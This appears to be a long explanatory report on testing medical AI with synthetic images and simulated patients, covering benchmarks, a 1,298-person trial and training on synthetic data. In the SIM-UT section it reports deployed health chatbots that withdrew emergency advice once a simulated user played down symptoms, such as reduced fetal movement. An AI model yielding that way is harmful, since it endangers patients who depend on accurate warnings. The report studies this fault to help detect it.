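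Another reason to doubt the ranking by MCC is that MCC depends on how common the disease is, as well as on how good the classifier is. A classifier that is right on 98% of both diseased and healthy slices has an MCC of 0.96 if half of the slices show disease, but only 0.69 if 2% do. The synthetic cohort probably copied each group's share of COVID-19 cases from the reference. If so, the two rankings could partly agree because the groups had the same disease rates, whatever the images looked like. Disease rates cannot explain the perfect ranking by recall, because recall does not depend on them.

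The generator was also poor at showing age. A separate classifier recognised the requested sex in about 85% of the synthetic images but the requested age group in only 33% to 37%, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five groups. Age may be hard to read from one CT slice even in a real patient. Still, it is odd that the cohort gave such a good ranking of groups defined by age. Copying from the reference could explain this.

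The study used one generator, one dataset and one type of classifier. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether synthetic patients from small groups can be used to rank different classifiers.

### A weakness that image corruption would miss

Mayer and colleagues released AdversarialAnatomyBench, a collection of images of rare anatomy, in December 2025 and later revised it. It can be used to check in the other direction, starting from a weakness on real images and asking whether a synthetic test would have found it. Each of the 100 rare images has a matching image of typical anatomy with the same question, such as how many kidneys are visible. Three medical students answered the same questions as the 25 VLMs.

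| Reader | Typical anatomy | Rare anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% |
| Mean of 25 VLMs | 71% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 37.0% |

The students lost 8 points on the rare images, so those were somewhat harder to read, but the models lost 43 on average. The models' wrong answers usually described normal anatomy. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models answered "two" in 96% of cases, and when a hand or foot had extra digits, they answered "five" in 74%. Mayer and colleagues picked the images by their anatomy, not by whether a model had failed on them, so the drop isn't inflated the way ImageNet-A's difficulty was.

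Accuracy on typical anatomy barely predicted accuracy on rare anatomy. Across all 25 models, the correlation between the two was only about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had the highest score on typical anatomy and one of the lower scores on rare anatomy. Random error in scores from 100 images weakens the correlation a little, but it is still far lower than on ImageNetV2, where clean accuracy almost fully predicted accuracy on the new images. Model rankings can therefore hold on a new dataset that resembles the old one but change when the new cases contradict what is normally true.

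Mayer and colleagues also degraded all the images to check whether poorer image quality could explain the gap between typical and rare anatomy. They lowered the resolution and contrast and added noise, at three levels of severity. At the most severe level, the longer side of the image was 128 pixels and the contrast was a quarter of the original. The gap persisted at every level. Image quality was therefore not the main cause, and degrading images of patients with typical anatomy would not have exposed the weakness.

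The tested models date from 2025, and the leading ones now have successors, so the percentages may not reflect the current size of the problem.

### Synthetic tests that could have found it

Flipping a real image is probably the easiest way to make a synthetic one. In a normal chest X-ray, the tip of the heart points to the patient's left. In a mirrored copy it points to the right, as in a patient with situs inversus. A tester could make thousands of these images in seconds and ask a model which side the heart points to. The tester would have to remove any side marker and state that the image is in the standard orientation, because otherwise a flipped image would be a reasonable explanation for the heart's position.

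Generative editing could produce some of the other cases. Adding a sixth finger to a photograph of a hand changes a small area, and the correct answer is clear. Mayer and colleagues mention earlier non-medical work by Vo and colleagues in which VLMs also gave the typical answer when familiar things had been altered. A horseshoe kidney is much harder to produce because the editor has to join the two kidneys across the middle of the body and keep the surrounding vessels plausible. An image generator may also share the VLMs' bias and draw two separate kidneys regardless of the prompt.

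Removing the image would suggest, but not prove, that a model ignores images when it answers. Without a scan, a model or a doctor asked how many kidneys a patient has should answer "two". The fault appears only when the image contradicts the expected answer and the model gives that answer anyway.

A misleading prompt can reveal a closely related fault using only ordinary images. In one experiment, Mayer and colleagues told three models that an image probably showed atypical anatomy, suggested a matching answer, and instructed them to answer differently only if the image gave direct evidence for another answer. On typical images, where the suggestion was wrong, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80% to 42% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 43%. On rare images, where the suggestion was right, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44% to 95%. The models evidently relied more on expectation than on the image, and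 the typical images alone would have been enough to show this. However, this test does not measure how often a model fails on rare anatomy without a misleading prompt.

Like RadEdit, all of these tests require the tester to suspect the weakness in advance.

Results also depend on how the question is framed. Mayer and colleagues wrote clinical questions for 70 of the images, such as whether one resuscitation team was enough for a delivery when the scan showed either a single baby or several. On these questions, GPT-5 was right for 88.6% of the rare cases and only 22.9% of the typical ones. It tended to choose the more cautious option, which was usually correct for rare anatomy and wrong for typical anatomy. Even with real images, then, the rate at which a model miscounts kidneys or babies does not translate directly into a rate of harmful decisions.

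### When can synthetic data estimate the true error?

The true error is the share of all relevant real patients on whom a model would be wrong. To compare it with the error on a synthetic test, divide the possible cases into many types. Let pᵢ be the share of real patients of type i and qᵢ the share of synthetic ones. Let aᵢ be the model's error rate on real cases of that type and bᵢ its error rate on synthetic ones. Then

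synthetic error − true error = Σ qᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ) + Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)aᵢ.

The first sum is the effect of unrealistic synthetic cases, on which the model fails more or less often than on real cases of the same type. The second is the effect of case types appearing in different proportions than in the real data.

For example, suppose 95% of patients have ordinary anatomy, on which a model is wrong 5% of the time, and 5% have unusual anatomy, on which it is wrong 60% of the time. The true error is

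0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 7.75%.

A generator that makes perfect images but leaves out unusual anatomy would give an error rate of 5%. One with the right mix of anatomy, but whose traces in the images double the error on ordinary cases, would give 12.5%. A generator with both faults would give 10%, and if its traces were slightly milder, it could match the real error rate of 7.75% by chance.

Synthetic images give the right error rate for a model if it fails on them as often as it fails on real images of the same type, even if they don't look real. This has to hold for each model tested. Synthetic images can still rank models correctly when the estimated error rates are wrong. For example, if a generator's faults add four percentage points to every model's error rate, the order stays the same. But if traces of editing affect one model and not another, the order can change even though both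 are tested on the same images.

A synthetic test can also estimate a model's true overall error well and reveal nothing about a rare weakness. Horseshoe kidney occurs in 1 person in 500, so if a model got every case of it wrong, those mistakes would add only 0.2 percentage points to its overall error. A synthetic test that left the condition out could still give nearly the right total.

### Small real samples against large synthetic ones

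Synthetic tests have an advantage when real cases are few, because a small real sample gives an uncertain answer. With n independent real cases and a true error rate p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). A very large synthetic test has almost no random error but may have a constant bias. It will be closer to the truth on average when

n < p(1 − p) ÷ bias².

With a true error of 10% and a bias of 3 points, a tester with fewer than 0.09 ÷ 0.0009 = 100 real cases would do better with the synthetic test. This fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that synthetic images did better in small groups and worse in large ones.

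The tester needs to know the bias, and measuring it takes real cases. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 points, just enough to detect a bias of 3 points, takes 400, four times the number at which the synthetic test stops being useful. The tester could instead measure the bias in well-represented groups and assume it is the same in small ones. The CT results give little support for that assumption, since the synthetic cohort's average error was 0.178 in the large groups and 0.081 in the small ones.

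### A method that keeps some real cases

Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, try to get a guaranteed estimate by combining synthetic data with a few hundred labelled real cases. They prove that, with enough data, the true error is at least

synthetic error − average difference in loss between real and synthetic cases of the same type.

Loss is the penalty for an answer, here 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. A better generator makes the difference smaller and the limit tighter. The proof assumes that the synthetic and real cases have the same mix of types.

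They also derive an upper limit, but it applies to an average that weights each type by its share of the synthetic data. They state that this average becomes equal to the true error as the types get smaller. That does not follow, because if a generator produces too few patients with unusual anatomy, dividing the cases more finely will not correct the shortage.

In a simulation where each case consisted of two numbers, the generator's data was moved further from the real data in ten steps. The true error was about 7%, and the gap between it and the lower limit grew from 1.5 to 3.7 points, almost in proportion to the mismatch. The quality of the generator mattered a great deal even in this simple setting.

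Their results on bank customers are a better warning for medicine. The task was to predict who would open a savings deposit, and one model's true error was 9.7%. When they trained a generator on about 13,600 customer records, the model's error on the generated records was 11.6%, a useful estimate. When they trained the generator on a small set instead, the estimate was 48.3%, about five times the true error.

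Of the 500 records in the small set, 40% were for customers who opened a deposit, compared with about 12% in the full data. This mismatch explains some of the overestimate, but probably not all of it, because even a direct calculation from the 500 real records gave a limit of only about 21%. A hospital with few real cases would also have little data to train a generator.

The combined method did far better with the same poor generator, and put the error at no less than 7.8%. The reason lies in how it uses the synthetic cases. It gathers them around each labelled real case and gives each one the value

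loss on synthetic case − |loss on synthetic case − loss on nearby real case|.

This value is always 0 if the model is right on the real case, and it can reach 1 only if the model is wrong on both the real and the synthetic case. The estimate therefore cannot exceed the model's error on the real cases, with each real case weighted by the number of synthetic ones around it. In effect, the generator only corrects how much each error on a real case counts.

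That division of labour seems sensible for a hospital with a few hundred labelled scans from an unrepresentative group of patients. But Hoang Thanh and colleagues have tried the method only on simulated data and tables, where it is much easier to tell which cases are close to each other than with images or text. In their main experiments, they also trained the generator on the same data they used to calculate the true error, as Ibrahim and colleagues largely did. The method also gives only a lower limit on the error, so a hospital could use it to learn that a model is wrong on at least 8% of patients, but not to rule out a true figure of 20%.

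## Do simulated patients expose the errors that real people meet?

People who ask a chatbot about their health decide what to mention, which questions to answer and whether to follow the advice. A test that rewords a single message leaves out these decisions. Testers therefore also use simulated patients, which can hold a whole conversation with a chatbot at little cost. But in a trial published in February 2026, simulated patients got much better results from the same chatbots than people did.

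### How testers build a simulated patient

For the woman whose ankles swelled after she started amlodipine, a simulated patient might have these parts:

1. A case description with the facts. In this version, she also gets slightly breathless on the stairs.
2. A persona. She is busy, writes short messages and can't remember the name of her tablet.
3. Disclosure rules. She mentions her ankles at once, but her breathlessness only if the chatbot asks.
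4. A conversation. Software passes messages between the language model playing the patient and the chatbot, until the patient ends the exchange or it reaches a set length.
5. A grader. A clinician or another language model checks the transcript, for example for a question about breathlessness.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated users to test chatbots that talk to people who may be suicidal. The team wrote 100 personas, 90 with some level of suicide risk, who differ in traits such as how readily they disclose that risk. In early versions, the simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The team then told them to leave once the chatbot stopped being useful, and many did so in apparent frustration.

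VERA-MH uses a language model to grade each conversation by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no. The model's chance-corrected agreement with clinicians was at least 0.77, about the same as the clinicians' agreement with each other.

That result supports the grader but doesn't show whether the patients are realistic. Researchers often check this by asking people how real the conversations seem. Evaluators gave the simulated patients in *VeriSim* (2026) an average of 4.05 out of 5 for realism. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) instead compares simulated patients with human actors, because privacy rules make real consultations hard to obtain. A chatbot could make different mistakes with real people even if the simulated conversations pass both checks.

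### A trial with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, directly tested whether simulated patients expose the errors that real people meet. The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults to act out ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that a patient should consider.

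The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or the website of Britain's National Health Service. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Naming one condition from the doctors' list counted as correct. Each group gave 600 answers.

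The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later replaced the participants with simulated patients.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users did, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If the chatbot users named a relevant condition in a third of their answers, the control group would do so in about 47%.

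The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists several has more chances to match the doctors' list. Comparing users with the control group is fairer because people wrote both sets of answers.

### Where the information got lost

When people described the scenarios in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less often than when the models received the full text. People named a relevant condition in their final answers at least 34 points less often than the models mentioned one in conversation.

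Missing information explains part of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. The user added symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Doctors deal with this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases. People seem to welcome questions from chatbots too. In a blinded comparison in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), participants with health questions of their own rated a chatbot that asked for more context as more helpful than one that did not.

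The second loss is harder to blame on the users, because most of the conditions the models suggested were wrong. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that participants named in their final answers, 38.7% were on the list, so participants were only slightly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

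Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The first got advice to seek emergency care, and the second got advice to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had said that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of bleeding around the brain, though Bean and colleagues present the difference in advice as inconsistency. The advice to lie down was still dangerous, because the symptoms both people described could mean meningitis. A simulated patient working from the written scenario would be less likely to leave out the sudden onset.

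### Repeating the trial with simulated patients

GPT-4o played every simulated patient, with instructions to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday language, keep messages fairly short and invent no symptoms. It had no persona beyond the scenario and no instruction to withhold information. It had ten conversations with each of the three models per scenario, 300 in total.

The simulated patients did almost exactly as well as the models alone on the level of care, so the simulation did not reproduce the loss seen with real people. It did better on naming conditions, reproducing 34 points of a loss of at least 60. A developer relying on the simulation would have learned that performance falls in conversation but greatly underestimated by how much.

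The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. If each had an independent 60% chance of being right, ten matching results would occur less than 1% of the time. The ten patients in each combination were therefore nearly copies of one another, and the 300 conversations gave little more information about how patients vary than 30 would have.

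Bean and colleagues tested whether the simulation could at least identify the hard scenarios by fitting a line that predicted human accuracy from simulated accuracy. With a slope of 1, a ten-point difference between two simulated scores would predict a ten-point difference between the corresponding human scores.

| Model | Slope, level of care | Slope, relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
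| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The slopes for level of care are less damning than they look. Suppose people are right 30% of the time in hard scenarios and 60% in easy ones, while simulated patients score 0% and 100%. The slope is then

(60 − 30) ÷ (100 − 0) = 0.3,

although the simulation has separated the hard scenarios from the easy ones perfectly. The simulation may therefore have had some value for ranking scenarios by level of care. For naming conditions, the slopes give no sign of any, although ten scenarios are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

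This test used a very simple simulated patient. One with varied personas and rules about what to leave out might come closer to the human results, but its designers would need data from real people to know how much it should leave out.

### Limits of the trial and newer evidence

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models now have much stronger successors. Participants were also acting, whereas a person who is really ill can answer questions that the scenario's writers did not foresee, but may also be frightened or in pain. The scenarios mostly covered familiar conditions, so the results may not apply to rare ones.

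Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on judging how urgently a patient needs care. They were right 63.6% of the time in a rigid exam format and 70.1% when the same cases were written like ordinary messages. This suggests that exam formats can understate a model's ability, but the study did not test how well real people describe their symptoms to a model or act on its reply.

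Better evidence comes from real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5, with 100 people who had urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE tracks missing information and asks for it before suggesting any diagnosis. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%.

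A system designed to ask questions can apparently get much of the information it needs from real patients. However, the study had no control group, and it excluded emergencies, mental health complaints and people whose main language was not English. The patients' own clinicians received AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have influenced their diagnoses. The study also did not test whether patients could pick the right diagnosis from the list, the step where performance dropped most in the UK trial.

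The developers had refined AMIE partly through conversations with simulated patients. Simulation can evidently be part of developing a system that works with real people, though the study does not show how much it contributed.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (May 2026) compared real and simulated users across about 1,000 chatbot conversations, 215 of them about general health, mental health or nutrition. They extracted the user's task from each real conversation and had seven simulators attempt the same task. Six were general models prompted to play either "a human user" or a detailed persona suited to the task. The seventh, UserLM, had been trained on real users' messages.

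To compare feedback, such as thanks, complaints and requests to try again, they calculated

distance = ½ × Σ |share among real users − share among simulated users|,

summed over the types of feedback. A distance of 0% means that the shares are identical. They used the same kind of score for personal details, such as illnesses and family relationships.

| Simulator | Words per conversation | Distance, feedback | Distance, personal details |
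|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, detailed persona | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, detailed persona | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, detailed persona | 412 | 25.4 | 89.0 |

The general models wrote far more than real users, disclosed more about themselves and were much easier to satisfy. A chatbot that never asks for missing details could therefore do well with these models but badly with real people. Detailed personas made the models disclose even more, probably because they worked those details into the conversation. Adding a rich life story may therefore make a simulated patient less realistic unless the instructions also limit what the patient reveals.

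Training on real messages clearly helped, but UserLM had two advantages. Its training data came from one of the two collections that supplied the real conversations, and the researchers limited its messages to 25 words, as its developers advised. The researchers compared how users behave but did not check whether a chatbot's score with UserLM is closer to its score with real people. UserLM is a promising starting point for a simulated patient, but it still needs that test.

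Other comparisons had similar results. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) found that simulated patients were more polite, structured and medically coherent than real ones. Outside medicine, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators. The simulators gave more positive feedback than the people did. More capable models did not reliably make more realistic simulators, so developers can't assume that newer models will solve the problem.

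### What simulated patients can still find

Simulated patients can expose a weakness even when they are poor at estimating how often it matters. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) used simulated patients to test a chatbot that asks about a patient's medical history and recommends an antidepressant. They built 60 medical profiles from US health records and varied how the patients spoke and behaved, producing 500 conversations.

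The chatbot has to match what a patient says to entries in a standard list of diagnoses, drugs and procedures. Its first choice was correct for 81.9% of items when patients had proficient health literacy, but for only 47.6% when their health literacy was limited. Its recommendations also became less accurate.

The researchers checked their simulated patients more thoroughly than most, and found that the patients expressed 96.6% of 8,210 medical facts accurately. The team also planted subtle errors, such as "prediabetes" for diabetes, to test whether the annotators would notice them. Agreement between the two annotators was 0.73 overall but only 0.30 on the planted errors, and their agreement with the language model used as a grader fell from 0.78 to 0.24. This kind of score understates agreement when nearly every item belongs to one category, as the planted errors did. Still, neither the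 annotators nor the grader reliably caught subtle mistakes, so the 96.6% may be a little high.

Annotators could also usually identify a simulated patient's speaking style (agreement 0.61) and whether the patient was cooperative, distracted or hostile (0.93). This shows that the model followed its instructions, but not that real people with limited health literacy talk this way. In the researchers' example, a simulated patient with limited health literacy calls Prozac "my morning pill" for "my nerves". Nobody could identify the drug from that description alone, so the size of the drop depends partly on how vague the researchers made the patients.

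The weakness is believable because people in the UK trial also left out details that the models needed. The developers could easily act on it by having the chatbot ask the patient to read the name on the packet, then running the same 500 conversations again. Repeating a test with hundreds of real patients after every change would be far slower.

In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) found a more dangerous fault in three health chatbots already deployed on WhatsApp in India, South Africa and Kenya. They tested versions based on MedGemma and on ChatGPT or Claude. Local experts checked the personas against samples of real conversations. The researchers told the simulated users to play down their symptoms because simulated users are otherwise too cooperative.

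The chatbots recognised emergencies at first but withdrew their advice when the simulated user made light of the problem. One agreed that a baby's reduced movements at 32 weeks of pregnancy "can be normal" after the user reasoned that babies sleep a lot. That reply was unsafe whatever the user's tone, although physicians do sometimes change their advice when a patient's tone changes. Two of the six researchers work for UserTrace, the company behind the test, but a developer can confirm the fault by reading the transcripts. The simulated users were instructed to play down emergencies, so how often the fault would affect real users depends on how often they do the same.

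### Do artificial tests rank medical chatbots correctly?

As with synthetic images, a test can get error rates wrong and still rank systems correctly. A study by Vishwanath and colleagues, published in Nature Medicine in June 2026, supports this for standard benchmarks. It compared three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two products made for clinicians (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI), according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

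All three general models beat both clinical products on MedQA exam questions and HealthBench health conversations. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, the best general model scored 97.4% on MedQA and 88.0% on HealthBench, while the better clinical product scored 89.6% and 62.6%. The general models also did better on real questions from physicians, so either benchmark would have led someone choosing between the two kinds of system to the same conclusion.

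The agreement is encouraging but is based on only five systems. A random ordering would put all three general models above both clinical products one time in ten. The top general model also differed between benchmarks, with Gemini leading on MedQA and GPT on HealthBench.

Physicians also know which details to include in a question and can judge the reply, so the ranking may not hold for patients. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, GPT-4o alone chose the right level of care 64.7% of the time and Llama 3 alone 48.8%. People who used either model did not do significantly better than the control group, who used their usual sources.

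## Does training on synthetic cases make models more reliable on real patients?

Developers who use synthetic cases to find a model's weakness often train the model on more cases of the same kind. The model then usually handles those cases better, but this doesn't show that it will do better on real patients. Most of the evidence about performance on real patients' data comes from image classifiers that take no text.

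### Three ways to train on synthetic cases

The simplest method is to mix altered cases into the training data. For example, each time the training program picks an X-ray showing pneumonia, it may blur the image, add noise or leave it unchanged, but the label stays "pneumonia". Developers can also mix in generated images.

Adversarial training replaces random changes with the most harmful change the program can find. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights, θ, to make its average loss on the training cases small. Adversarial training instead solves

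minimise over θ: average over cases x of [ max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ) ],

where δ is a perturbation and Δ is the set of allowed ones, such as changes of at most a few brightness levels per pixel. The usual way to search for the worst δ is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. The program calculates, for every pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would increase the loss.
2. It moves each pixel a small step in the harmful direction.
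3. It trims any change that exceeds the limit.
4. After several rounds, it trains the model on the resulting image with the original label.

With ten rounds, each update to the model takes about eleven times as much calculation as in ordinary training.

The third method pretrains the model on a large synthetic set and then fine-tunes it on a smaller real set, usually in smaller steps, so real images determine the final adjustments. The type of fine-tuning may also matter. In segmentation tests by Cui and colleagues, LoRA lost about twice as much performance on corrupted images as full fine-tuning did.

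### Tests on the same kinds of damage

In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) tested the first method on 12 medical image datasets, using a small image classifier that takes no text. They chose corruptions to suit each type of image, such as air bubbles for pathology slides and speckle noise for ultrasound. During training, the program randomly picked either no corruption or one corruption and its severity.

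Without training on corrupted images, the classifier's average AUROC on them was 0.841. Training on all the corruptions raised it by 0.092. When Di Salvo and colleagues left out the category they were about to test, for example by training without any blur and then testing on blur, the gain was only 0.040. More than half of the benefit therefore depended on training with the same category of corruption used in the test. For microscope images of tissue, the gain fell from 0.093 to 0.009, so almost all of the benefit depended on this match.

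RandAugment, a standard method that makes generic changes such as adjusting brightness and contrast, raised the average by 0.039. When the tested category was missing from training, the medical corruptions did better than RandAugment on five datasets, worse on six and the same on one. So medical knowledge about likely defects helped a lot when the developers guessed the defect correctly, but made little difference otherwise. The comparison used only simulated defects, so it can't show whether either method helps with real ones.

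*Robust Pre-Training of Medical Vision-and-Language Models* (Filvantorkaman and Piri, February 2026) describes Robust-MMR, a method for training a VLM on altered cases. It hides parts of a medical image and its caption, and the model learns to fill them in. It may also add noise to what remains of the image, change its contrast or remove a region, and it may drop sentences from the remaining text, replace words with synonyms or cut off the end. The amount hidden varies separately for image and text, so the model sometimes has to rely almost entirely on one of them.

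Two other loss terms encourage stable internal representations. One makes the representations of similar cases from different sources more alike. The other keeps the representation of a case similar whether the model receives the image, the text or both. Filvantorkaman and Piri pretrained the model on about 300,000 captioned images and then fine-tuned it to answer medical questions.

They added noise to the images in VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, and cut off part of the text. Accuracy on these altered questions was 69.1% without the robustness methods. It rose to 71.8% with the damaged training inputs, 73.9% when they added the term for different sources, and 75.6% with all the methods. However, pretraining also used noise and missing text, so the gain of 6.5 points has the same limitation as the larger gain in MedMNIST-C.

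Testing on other question sets is closer to clinical practice. Robust-MMR scored 74.6% on SLAKE and 77.0% on VQA-2019, about five points above CPRD, the best of the older methods in the comparison. On VQA-RAD, Robust-MMR's score fell 4.4 points from familiar to unfamiliar data, compared with 8.1 points for CPRD.

These results are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of the altered cases, because CPRD differs from Robust-MMR in other ways too. Filvantorkaman and Piri added the robustness methods one at a time only in the test with artificial damage. They also report two accuracies for Robust-MMR on ordinary VQA-RAD questions, 83.3% and 80.4%, without explaining the difference. They acknowledge that artificial damage and a change of dataset may not capture real clinical variation, and suggest testing on data from several hospitals with a record of which scanner produced each image.

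### Pooling or pretraining on CT scans

Ibrahim and colleagues, whose synthetic CT images worked well for ranking patient groups, also used their generator to make training data. The task was again to detect COVID-19 in single CT slices, and the classifier took no text. They generated 40,000 slices, with 2,000 for each combination of sex, age group (five in all) and COVID-19 status.

One comparison tested two ways of training on nearly the same data. The first pooled 500 real slices with the 40,000 synthetic ones. The second pretrained on the synthetic slices and then fine-tuned on 585 real ones. The table shows the mean MCC over ten groups defined by age and sex, and the MCC of the worst group.

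| Training data | Mean MCC | Worst-group MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real slices | 0.784 | 0.172 |
| 500 real and 40,000 synthetic, pooled | 0.696 | 0.157 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic, pooled | 0.852 | 0.31 |
| 40,000 synthetic, then 585 real | 0.805 | 0.524 |

Pooling failed with 500 real slices probably because the classifier hardly saw them. It trained on batches of 64 slices, and an average batch contained

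64 × 500 ÷ 40,500 ≈ 0.8

real slices. A useful control would be to repeat the real slices until they made up half of each batch. If pooling then worked as well as pretraining, the order of training would matter less than the share of real data.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, pretraining on synthetic slices helped only when the synthetic set was balanced by age and sex. When it had the same uneven mix as the real training set, the classifier did worse than one trained on real data alone, however many real slices they used for fine-tuning. These results show that the data contributed to the improvement along with the training schedule, although Ibrahim and colleagues credit only the schedule.

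They also describe the method as about 100 times more efficient with real data, because 585 real slices did better than 58,499. This leaves out the 62,829 labelled real slices used to train the generator, so the whole process needed more real data than the classifier it beat. The test set also appears to be the same 62,829 slices. If so, the generator could have passed on features of the test patients to the classifier, and the worst-group score of 0.524 may be too high. In any case, all the real slices came from one public collection, so the experiment provides little evidence about other hospitals.

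### X-rays from other hospitals

The best evidence on external data comes from *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a generator, RoentGen-v2, on about 68,000 chest X-rays from one hospital in Boston. It makes X-rays from a prompt containing the patient's age, sex, race or ethnicity, and the conclusion of a radiology report. For each report, they generated images for every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. They then discarded images for which other classifiers' predictions did not match the requested patient characteristics, leaving 565,154 synthetic X-rays.

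They then used four methods to train disease classifiers that take no text, and tested them on real X-rays from the Boston hospital (MIMIC-CXR) and from four external collections. The table gives the average AUROC over the diseases.

| Test set | 66,000 real | 565,000 synthetic | Both, pooled | Synthetic, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
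| NIH | 0.661 | Similar to pooled | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

On CheXpert, the synthetic-only result was 0.715, a gain of 0.015 over the real-data result of 0.700 reported elsewhere in the paper. One passage gives the real-data result as 0.661, which would make the gain 0.054. This seems to be a slip, because 0.661 is the NIH result and has the same confidence interval.

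Training on synthetic X-rays alone gave slightly worse results than training on real ones at the Boston hospital that supplied the data, but better results on at least two external collections. On VinDr, the difference between 0.635 and 0.641 could easily be chance. Pooling real and synthetic images did not improve results at the Boston hospital but did on three of the four external collections. We would expect this pattern if the synthetic images made the classifier more robust rather than better overall.

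Pretraining on synthetic images and fine-tuning on real ones gave the highest AUROC on all five test sets, although on CheXpert its lead over pooling the two was negligible. On average, AUROC was 0.045 higher than with real data alone, which the paper reports as a relative increase of 6.5%. This means the classifier would correctly rank about 450 more of every 10,000 pairs of a diseased and a healthy patient. Fine-tuning on fewer than 10,000 real images was enough to match the classifier trained on all 66,000.

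Part of this improvement was general, since performance also rose in Boston. The average external AUROC was about 0.09 below the Boston result with real data alone, and about 0.07 below after pretraining on synthetic images. Pretraining therefore closed roughly a quarter of the gap, which is worthwhile, but most of the gap remained.

It is not obvious why the synthetic images helped, because the generator's X-rays came from the same hospital and contained no new patients. The balanced mix of patients may have contributed, as it did in the CT experiment. The generator had also learned from the radiology reports, which contain more detail than the classifiers' labels. Alternatively, the pretrained classifier may have done better simply because it had much more training on chest X-rays. The comparison classifiers started from weights learned on everyday photographs and then trained on the real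 X-rays. Moroianu and colleagues could test this explanation by training a classifier for equally long on the real X-rays, with ordinary changes such as small rotations.

### Effects on patient groups

Moroianu and colleagues also measured underdiagnosis, the rate at which a classifier reports "no finding" for patients who do have a finding. Pretraining on synthetic images reduced the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates by 19.3% on average. For PadChest patients grouped by age and sex, the gap fell from 0.603 to 0.490, which is a clear improvement, but a gap of 49 percentage points is still very large.

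The underdiagnosis gap between groups also depends on how often a classifier predicts "no finding". A classifier that predicts this less often will miss less disease in every group, and the gap will tend to shrink even if the classifier is no better at telling sick people from healthy ones. Classifiers trained only on synthetic data had the smallest underdiagnosis gaps by age and sex, although their AUROC was lower than that of the pretrained classifiers.

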